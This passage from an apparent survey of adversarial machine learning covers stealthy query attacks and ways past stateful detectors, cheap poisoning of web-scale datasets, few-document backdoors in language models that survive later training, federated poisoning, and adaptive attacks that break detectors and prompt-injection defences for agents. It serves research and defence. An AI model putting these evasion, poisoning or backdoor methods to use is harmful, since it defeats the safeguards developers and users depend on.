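The Boundary Attack needs 4,555 queries here but more than 100,000 in its original form because the number depends on when the researchers stop the attack. A Euclidean distance of 10 is about thirty times the average distance that Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed to reach the easiest wrong answer on ImageNet. These counts are also hard to compare with those for score-based attacks. RayS needed 328 queries and NES with full scores needed 11,550, but the NES attacker had to get one chosen wrong answer, while the RayS attacker accepted any.

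Debenedetti and colleagues' main objection is that attackers don't pay the same price for every query. If somebody uploads a holiday photo to a social network, the site publishes it. If the site's filter flags an upload as pornographic, the site may restrict or close the account. They therefore propose this measure of cost:

cost = Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, c_0 the small cost of any query, Q_flagged the number that the classifier flags as bad, and c_flagged the extra cost of each flagged query. The extra cost depends only on the classifier's verdict, so it applies to a flagged picture of a puppy but not to a pornographic image that gets through. The table treats the original class as the forbidden content, so between 50% and 84% of the queries would have been flagged. Score-based attacks would probably be flagged more often, because they usually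 start from the forbidden image itself and have little reason to leave the flagged region before they succeed. A transfer attack prepared entirely on a surrogate causes no flags until its final attempt.

### Spending fewer flagged queries

Binary search keeps the total number of queries low, but the classifier flags about half of them. An attacker can instead start at the misclassified image and move towards the original in small steps until the classifier flags one. This method comes from an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, in which someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up floor by floor.

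Suppose the attacker divides the line into 1,024 steps. Binary search takes ten queries, about five of them flagged. Going step by step takes about 512 queries on average and up to 1,024, with one flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can take strides of 32 steps until the first flag, then go back one stride and take single steps. That needs at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues built these searches into existing attacks. They couldn't do the same for queries that only test whether a random direction fools the model, because about half of those get flagged whatever the attacker does. OPT needs the most total queries of any attack in the table, but it uses nearly all of them to measure distances, so its stealthy version needed 686 flagged queries, fewer than HopSkipJump's 953.

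They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of pornographic images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another such detector had labelled as pornographic. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. By the cost formula, the stealthy attack costs less once a flag costs about as much as an ordinary query, and less than half as much when a flag costs 1,000 times as much as a query. The altered images visibly differed from the originals, by up to 32 brightness steps, but still showed the same content. The detector accepted only images whose colour values were whole numbers from 0 to 255, which ruled out the tiny adjustments that many published attacks rely on.

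The detector's owner charged the same for every query and penalised nobody, so the experiment measured flags but not their consequences. To estimate the consequences, Debenedetti and colleagues used the platforms' published rules as of 2023. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, and Facebook users could upload 1,000 photos to one album. If seven flags use up an account, the stealthy attacker needs 12 accounts and the ordinary attacker needs 25. This estimate treats every flag as a violation and every restricted account as lost, although an attacker could wait a day and use the account again. However, a platform might notice a dozen new accounts uploading versions of the same picture.

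They estimate that a flagged query costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Even so, the savings from stealth are doubtful for some attacks. The stealthy version of HopSkipJump reduced the median number of flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but needed a median of more than a million unflagged ones. At those medians, stealth lowers the total cost only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day, so one account would have needed more than 15 months to send the unflagged queries.

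*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion, argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. This seems right for a platform that acts after seven, unless the attacker has many accounts. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) complains instead that the stealthy attacks ignored the burden of unflagged queries and used millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues' own ImageNet medians are about 200,000 unflagged queries per hundred flagged ones, which is still a lot of uploads. *Rewriting the Budget* proposes attacks that account for both kinds of query, so an attacker who faces a modest penalty for flags doesn't have to treat them as ruinous.

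### Watching for similar queries

A defender can also look at the pattern of queries, whether or not the classifier flags any of them. Label-only attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a defence that uses a neural network to measure how similar each query is to earlier ones. This defence easily detected the best query attacks of the time.

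*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) applies a stateful defence to attackers who try to make a model perform a different task. The system stores a user's recent queries, and once it has k of them, it compares each new query with the stored ones. If they are too similar, it records a detection and empties the store, so it can record at most one detection for every k + 1 queries. With k set at 50, an attack of 1,752 queries would cause at most 34 detections. The test assumed that all of the attacker's queries came from one user. An attacker who spread them over many accounts would weaken any monitor that keeps a separate store for each account.

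The paper that introduced stateful detection also described a way around it, called query blinding. The attacker disguises each query, for example by altering the image in a way that shouldn't change the model's answer much, so that consecutive queries no longer look alike to the monitor. Other attackers probe the defence to learn how different two queries must be to avoid detection, then make theirs just different enough.

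Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against such monitors, and an attacker probably needs small steps to evade one kind of defence and larger steps to evade the other. Moving along a line in a thousand small steps avoids flags but produces a thousand almost identical images in a row. Larger steps would make the images less alike but the measurements coarser.

Defenders have to decide how similar two queries must be before they count as suspicious. If only near-copies count, an attacker can easily stay below the threshold. A looser rule catches more attackers but also flags more ordinary users, such as someone who uploads several photos of the same birthday cake. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes combining a looser rule with a check on how the model's scores change over the sequence of queries, since scores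 during an attack follow a pattern that scores in ordinary use don't. A defender can run this check even if users see only labels. The paper also presents a low-resource attack on the similarity measure used by Blacklight, an earlier monitor.

On sequences that mixed ordinary and malicious queries, the new method detected every attack, while the best earlier method detected 97%. It also reduced the false-positive rate from 42% to 6%, which may still be too high for a busy service. If one sequence in 10,000 came from an attacker and the same rate held for ordinary traffic, a million sequences would include 100 attacks and produce about 60,000 false alarms.

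## What can an attacker who reaches the training data do?

An attacker who reaches the training data can train new mistakes into a model, while one who can only query the model has to find mistakes it already makes. How much this helps the attacker depends on details that papers often reduce to a phrase such as "the attacker poisons 1% of the data".

### What a poisoning threat model has to fix

A usable threat model for poisoning has to settle at least five things:

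- Amount: how many training examples the attacker can add or change, and what share of the whole they make up.
- Labels: whether the attacker also writes the labels. The competitor who poisoned the SpamBayes filter could write emails, but the operator always marked them as spam.
- Appearance: whether the examples have to look correct. A photo of a frog labelled "aeroplane" would not survive a quick check by a person, but many large datasets get no such check.
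- Knowledge: what the attacker knows about the rest of the training data and about the model that will learn from it.
- Test input: whether the attacker can also alter what the model sees after deployment, for example to add a backdoor's trigger.

### A problem inside a problem

An evasion attacker searches for the best change to one input while the model stays fixed. A poisoning attacker's changes alter the model itself, so the search has two levels:

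choose D_p in Φ to maximise A(w*), where w* = argmin over w of L(D_clean ∪ D_p, w)

The inner level, on the right, is the victim's training, which finds the parameters w* that minimize the average loss L on the genuine data D_clean and the poisoned data D_p combined. The outer level is the search in Biggio and Roli's formula, which finds the poisoned set that produces the best model for the attacker's goal A, among the sets that the attacker's capabilities allow (Φ).

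A simple spam filter might count only exclamation marks and block any message whose count reaches the midpoint between the averages for legitimate mail and spam. If those averages are 1 and 9, it blocks messages with five or more. A spammer wants a message with seven to get through, and can add ten messages, labelled as legitimate, to the 90 genuine ones in the training data. If each added message contains k exclamation marks, the legitimate average becomes (90 + 10k)/100 and the midpoint becomes 4.95 + 0.05k. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the filter's calculation of the midpoint is the inner level and the spammer's choice of k is the outer level. Setting k to 42 is enough to push the midpoint above seven.

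Now suppose the operator discards any message with more than 20 exclamation marks. The spammer then needs 25 messages instead of 10. Restricting what the messages can look like has increased the number needed, which is one reason a paper has to state both.

Training this filter takes one division. Training a neural network can take days, and the attacker would have to repeat it for every candidate set of poisoned examples, so most attacks use a shortcut. In the feature collision attack, each poisoned image x solves

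minimise ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

Here f is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its features), x_t is the image the attacker wants misclassified, x_b is an ordinary "base" image, and β sets how closely x must resemble x_b. Suppose x_t is a particular photo of an aeroplane and x_b is a photo of a frog. Then x should look like a frog to a person, and its correct label is "frog", but its features are nearly the same as those of the aeroplane photo. A classifier trained to label x "frog" will probably label the aeroplane photo "frog" too.

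The convex polytope attack uses several poisoned images, arranged so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. If the network's last layer separates the classes with a straight boundary and all the poisoned images are on the frog side, the target must be there too.

Both shortcuts assume that f barely changes during the victim's training. This is reasonable if the victim retrains only the last layer of a ready-made network. It fails if the victim trains from scratch, because f doesn't exist yet when the attacker prepares the images.

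### Three goals

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy chooses A to be the model's average loss on ordinary inputs. For one chosen error, A rewards a low loss on the wrong label for a single input. For a backdoor, A rewards a low loss on the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present, together with normal behaviour whenever it is absent. The goals call on different capabilities:

| Goal | Amount of data | Labels | Knowledge | Test input | What the operator notices |
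| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower overall accuracy | Usually a large share | Wrong labels are the simplest method | Little for crude attacks | No control needed | Worse results, if there is something to compare them with |
| One chosen error | Few examples | Not needed in clean-label attacks | The exact target input, and a good surrogate model | No control needed | Nothing in the average accuracy |
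| Backdoor | Few examples | Simple attacks write the label or text, others do without | Little for simple attacks | Somebody has to supply the trigger | Nothing, unless a tester happens on the trigger |

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) give a mathematical reason for this difference in quantity for language models in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They measure damage by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A well-trained model's parameters are at a minimum of the loss on clean data. If a share ε of the data is poisoned and training responds smoothly, the parameters move a distance proportional to ε. Near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the damage grows as ε². An attacker with a tenth of the share would do a hundredth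 of the damage.

When Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage did follow a power of ε, but the exponent wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They hypothesize that rare but informative examples break the smoothness assumption in real language models. To measure the effect at all, they had to corrupt a larger share of the data than backdoor studies do.

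The valley argument doesn't rule out a backdoor. Clean data constrain the model only on inputs like those they contain, so if the trigger is a string that never occurs in them, they barely constrain what the model does after it.

### Old attacks under common conditions

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) surveys more than 100 papers on poisoning attacks and defences from the previous 15 years. The attacks' success rates are hard to compare because the experiments differ in network, dataset, training method and limits on the attacker. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) therefore re-created the original tests of four attacks on classifiers of small photos in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, each target a single image, while the clean-label backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor use a small patch as the trigger. Across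 100 trials each, the re-created attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time. Developers normally train image classifiers on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the pictures, but neither single-image attack had been tested under this condition. With this and a standard training algorithm, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded as little as 18% of the time against a more widely used network. When the victim's network differed from the one the attacker had used to prepare the images, three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time.

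Feature collision's success rate also dropped to 7% when the researchers merely mirrored the target photo. This may be the most damaging result for claims about the physical world, because an attacker who wants a camera to miss a certain car will rarely know exactly which picture the camera will take.

Some of the original results came from narrow experiments. The feature collision tests mostly tried to get aeroplanes classified as frogs, with 30 trials per experiment, and success varied a lot when Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the pairs of classes at random. Several poisoned images that were supposed to look natural did not, including a "cat" that was unrecognisable.

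Six attacks were run under the same rules. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images, which meant 25 of 2,500 for fine-tuning and 500 for training from scratch. Each colour value in those images could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Re-created original test | Fine-tuning, network known | Fine-tuning, network unknown | Training from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
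| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26% |

Witches' Brew did best against training from scratch. It uses a different shortcut, searching for poisoned images that push the model's parameters in the same direction as training directly on the attacker's goal would, so it doesn't depend on fixed features.

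The table is a fair test of what the papers claimed, since they described their images as able to pass inspection. It is a worse guide to the danger for datasets that nobody inspects. The original test of convex polytope allowed changes of 25.5 steps, and that of feature collision had no fixed limit. An attacker can go back to those settings if no person will ever look at the images. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that escaping automated checks may often matter more than fooling a human viewer.

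They also questioned the usual practice of measuring the attacker's budget as a share of the training data. When they kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend, and whether the feature collision or convex polytope attack looked stronger depended on the size of the set.

For some models, the percentage of poisoned data is the right measure. The exclamation-mark filter averages its data, so if the operator has 900 genuine messages instead of 90, the spammer needs 241 poisoned ones instead of 25. But the percentage describes a real attacker only once somebody works out how that attacker would get the examples into the dataset.

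### Buying a share of the web

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that a very large literature assumes attackers can reach the training data. They found two ways a low-skilled outsider could do so.

One attack targets large collections of captioned images. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, their maintainers usually publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. The picture at an address can change after the maintainer has indexed it. For example, if a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and serve a different picture. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different data.

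They checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and were for sale. These domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M. For $60, an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of either dataset, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.1% of COYO-700M. Older and smaller datasets were more exposed. In a collection of faces from 2014, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.61%. COYO-700M was released during the study, and 0.1% of it was already for sale at that price on the day of release, because domains had expired during the nearly one year its maintainers took to compile it.

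This matters because people still download the data. The researchers bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every request, and counted visitors that asked for nearly all of the listed images on those domains. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but found no sign that anyone had used the method.

The attacker in this setting cannot change the captions but can choose which captioned pictures to replace. Carlini and colleagues tested on their own machines whether that is enough to make a model give a chosen picture a chosen wrong label. They picked captions in LAION-400M that suited the goal and whose images an attacker could have taken over for $1,000. They replaced 1,000 of these images, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The attack worked in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack made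 a safety filter flag a chosen harmless picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

The second route is through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even after volunteers removed it from the live site. Using public records of past edits, and without editing anything themselves, the researchers estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia was open to such timed edits. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%.

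The 6.5% is a cautious estimate of what well-timed edits could achieve, since it allows only one attempt per article and an attacker could repeat an edit that volunteers had undone. But it doesn't account for limits on editing and blocked addresses, which Carlini and colleagues expect would probably stop a real attacker from reaching that share. Wikipedia made up 1.5% of the Pile, a collection of text for training language models, so even 6.5% of Wikipedia would have been about 0.1% of the Pile.

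Both routes have partial remedies. A maintainer can publish a hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes, and users can discard files that don't match. Six of the datasets adopted this after the researchers reported the problem. But the check also discards many harmless images, because honest websites resize and re-encode their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. Holding each Wikipedia snapshot back for a day, so that it could include trusted editors' corrections, would catch about 90% of the bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

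### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier work on language models mostly assumed that an attacker poisons a fixed percentage of the training data. An influential 2024 study let its attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data, the text on which a model first learns. Developers train bigger models on more text, so this assumption implies that poisoning a bigger model takes proportionally more documents and becomes impractical at scale.

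Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and ran every combination with three random seeds.

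Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and gibberish afterwards. The researchers compared the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger, and treated a rise of 50 as a sign of visibly degraded output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

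The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows that total as a percentage of the training data, and how many documents an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of the data instead. The last row applies the same arithmetic to a larger size than the experiment tested.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
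| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |
| 500 billion (not tested) | 10 trillion | 0.000004% | 6 million |

The experiment suggests that an attacker needs to plant only a few hundred documents to compromise the largest model tested, whereas a defender relying on the 0.1% figure in the older work would conclude that the attacker needs 150,000.

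Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer trains the model on examples of good answers. They taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to these runs implies that an attacker would need only about five more poisoned examples for the largest set than for the smallest, although they warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

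"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" concludes that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger dataset offers more places to insert documents while the number required stays nearly the same. The experiments tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so the number needed could have drifted between 100 and 250 as models grew without the experiments detecting it, although the models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, which is some evidence against this. The number is also near-constant only within one training recipe. On GPT-3.5-turbo, a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) raised the number of examples required from 20 to 90.

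Producing gibberish on cue is also easy for a model to learn, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They left open whether a more useful backdoor takes more examples, and whether one planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a small test of survival, they trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 training examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters the rate fell almost to zero.

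*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the backdoor was a hidden call to an outside tool. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor, even when they were nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This supports the claim about counts, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and suggests that 250 isn't a universal threshold. There was also an upper limit, because the clean examples taught the model to misbehave only on the trigger, and the backdoor stopped being hidden when poisoned examples outnumbered them.

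*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines whether backdoors survive in fine-tuned models. Its training set contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these refusals gave the attack a success rate above 90% when the trigger was present. Those 90 examples were 0.4% of the whole training set, so a reported poisoning rate can depend on which total is used. Later preference training, in which the model learned from unpoisoned pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.5% of the refusals.

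Backdoors from pretraining may last longer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests a backdoor meant to make models issue a harmful command, following them through pretraining and three later stages. For one design of poisoned document, the success rate in a model with 4 billion parameters was about 1% after pretraining, 16% after fine-tuning and 12.5% after the last stage. The ranges were wide, from 2% to 22% after the last stage, and the smallest model never got above 4%. Identically trained models without the poison never showed the behaviour. Ordinary later training evidently doesn't always erase a backdoor, and a test straight after pretraining can underestimate it. Souly and colleagues' backdoor may have faded because their clean examples directly contradicted its behaviour.

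### Many phones, one model

In federated learning, many devices train one model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to some of the devices, each device computes an update from its own data, and the server uses the average of these updates to change the model. Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning to predict the next word. Anyone who controls a device can try to poison the model, either by feeding the device bad data or by breaking into its software and sending the server any update they choose. Sending arbitrary updates is much more powerful but much harder to do on many devices.

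Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found that earlier papers on lowering a federated model's accuracy assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. From surveys and discussions with experts, the researchers put the realistic limit at 0.1% of devices for an attacker who supplies bad data and 0.01% for one who alters model updates. These limits are informed guesses. Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of $25 each, before the attacker hires anyone to run them.

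Attackers who control a small share of phones do less harm partly because the server seldom selects a compromised one. If the server picks 50 phones per round and 0.01% of all phones are compromised, about 0.5% of rounds include a compromised phone. If 25% are compromised, an average round includes twelve or thirteen.

The researchers tested existing attacks and stronger ones they designed. The table shows the accuracy of models trained with plain averaging, which has no protection against attack. The first two tasks are recognising handwritten characters and small photos, and the third uses purchase records.

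| Task | No attack | Bad data on 0.1% of devices | Altered updates from 0.01% of devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust, and it is more robust than earlier claims that a single compromised device could ruin training would suggest. But a ten-point drop in accuracy on handwriting is not small. They argue that even a drop of three to seven points would be serious for a company, since a rival could cause it and the company might never learn that better accuracy was possible. They also report that plain averaging was the only rule adopted in working applications.

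Norm-bounding takes little computation and helps a great deal. The server shrinks any update that is longer than a set limit. Suppose honest updates have length 1 and one of 50 phones sends an update of length 1,000. Plain averaging moves the model by 20 in the attacker's direction, but a limit of 1 reduces that to 0.02. With defences of this kind, even attackers who controlled 1% of the devices lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Limiting how many examples each phone could contribute was also highly effective against bad data.

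These results assume that the company keeps out fake devices. An attacker who could register millions of them would control far more than 0.01% of devices, for far less than the phones would cost. The study also covers only attacks on overall accuracy, where poisoned updates have to outweigh honest ones. A backdoor in the same system might need fewer devices, because honest phones that never see the trigger send few updates that would correct it.

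## Must a defence assume that the attacker knows it?

Google's defence for Gmail's file classifier scrambles each file with a secret key. Google's researchers published the method, so only the key has to stay secret. The idea of combining a public design with a small secret comes from cryptography. *The Taboo Trap* (2018), a paper on detecting altered inputs, traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a cryptographer who argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy captures it and learns everything except the key. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), Kerckhoffs was writing about military communication. An army can change a key quickly, but it can't redesign its cipher every time it loses a manual.

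Following Kerckhoffs's principle, Carlini and colleagues think researchers should assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, even if the attacker can only query the model. They allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A defence that adds the same secret numbers to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker who can predict the normal output can find the numbers by subtraction.

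An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, while a static attack is fixed in advance, usually because someone built it to beat an older system.

### Three attackers of a detector

By 2017 many researchers had stopped trying to make neural networks classify altered images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors against three attackers:

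- The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters, and tries to fool both models at once.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. One detector, which read the network's inner layers, caught 99% of images altered by simple attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 28% of natural ones.

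Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered pictures of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in the natural pictures and slightly above zero in the altered ones. Colour photos have no such border, and the detector didn't work on them.

### Two models, one objective

To fool a classifier and a detector together, the attacker writes one objective with a term for each. Carlini and Wagner did this for a detector that estimates how familiar an image looks, by comparing the network's internal representation of it with those of training images in the same class. In slightly simplified form, the attacker's problem is

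minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ℓ_class(x′) + ℓ_detect(x′)]

where

ℓ_class(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of the target class, 0)

ℓ_detect(x′) = max(u(x′) − ε, 0)

‖x′ − x‖² is the squared distance between the original and the altered image. The constant c sets how much weight the attacker gives to success relative to keeping the change small. u(x′) measures how unfamiliar the altered image is to the detector, and ε is the median of u over the training images. Each ℓ term falls to zero once the attacker has fooled the corresponding model.

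Suppose a picture of a stop sign scores 5 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit", and the attacker wants "speed limit". The classifier term starts at 5. If u is 2 and ε is 3, the detector term starts at 0. An attacker who ignores the detector might stop changing the image when both classes score 3, so that the classifier term is 0. But if the changes have raised u to 7, the detector term is 4 and the detector would probably flag the image. The informed attacker keeps looking for changes that lower u without letting the score for "stop" rise above the score for "speed limit" again.

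The only protection the detector provides is that the final image is usually further from the original. On handwritten digits the average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is enough for people to start noticing the changes. On colour photos the detector was useless, because it rated 80% of the altered images as more typical than the originals.

An attack's success can depend heavily on the exact form of its objective. Another detector ran the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and flagged an image if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it with a combined objective failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. If they had stopped there, they could have truthfully reported that the defence usually withstood an attacker who knew everything about it.

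The attack failed because the detector's measure varied so widely that no value of c worked. Carlini and Wagner replaced the objective with the average classifier loss over many fixed random versions of the network, and then fooled the detector 98% of the time. The changes to colour photos had to be about five times as large as without the defence, but were still invisible. They considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

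Five detectors added no robustness against an attacker with perfect knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Hiding the parameters from the attacker also helped little. In one test, the defender trained on half of the data and the attacker trained a copy of the defence on the other half. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

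### Gradients that lead nowhere

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that they spoiled the gradient an attacker would follow to find altered images that fool the model, but such images still existed.

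Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and an attacker who relies on it learns nothing. Raising the value to 0.71 does change the row, so the attacker can still influence the classifier.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes. Gradients can be shattered, as in this example. They can be random, because the defence makes random choices for each input. They can also vanish or explode, because the defence passes the input through a very long computation. For shattered gradients, they ran the real defence forwards but calculated the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random choices.

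These methods completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. The table shows four of them.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding, plus training on attacked images | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image, for example by rebuilding it from patches of clean images | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
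| Randomly resizing and padding the image | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards typical images | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

A CIFAR-10 model trained on attacked images without thermometer encoding was about 47% accurate under the same budget, so the encoding appears to have made the model less robust. Both of the defences whose claims survived relied on training on attacked images.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an evaluation has gone wrong, such as an attacker with less access doing better than one with more. The designers of thermometer encoding reported that their direct attack left the model 80% accurate, while images prepared on another model left it 67% accurate. An attacker with full access can always use such images too, so the direct attack must have been badly designed.

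This qualifies Carlini and Wagner's rule, proposed the year before, that if the perfect-knowledge attack fails, the limited-knowledge attack will fail too. The rule is true of the best possible attacks but not of the ones researchers happen to try.

### Thirteen defences that had already passed

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which came with an adaptive evaluation, and broke every one. Most were no more robust than a model without the defence.

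They needed no new techniques. Many designers had reused an attack built for a different defence. Others had added unnecessary terms that made the search harder. Some had chosen an objective that didn't correspond to success, so even a perfect search would have failed. Suppose, for example, that a defence rejects any image the classifier is unsure about. An attack that only lowers the score of the right answer may leave the classifier unsure and the image rejected, however long it runs. Raising the score of one wrong answer would work better.

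Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers on breaking defences were partly to blame, because they showed the final successful attack but not how anyone found it. Another, simpler reason may be that designers who break their own defence have nothing to publish.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to get one example of each idea, not at random, but they reported every defence they had initially selected. They conclude that the evidence for the defences was worthless, but not necessarily the ideas themselves. They also found that no single attack would have beaten all thirteen, and conclude that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated. The claim that a defence "withstood adaptive attacks" is therefore only as strong as the effort and skill behind those attacks. Stacking weak defences doesn't get around the problem, since *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that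 the combinations were not much harder to beat than their individual parts.

### The same mistake with language models

Defences for language models mostly target jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, users try to get a model to produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for another person. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for agents, models that can use tools such as email or payment systems.

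Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on two agents, using 100 test cases. Without any defence, ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time on one agent and 9% on the other. The defences usually lowered these rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 50% for every combination of defence and agent they tested. Two kinds of detector caught between 34% and 72% of the ordinary attacks but at most 10% of the adapted ones.

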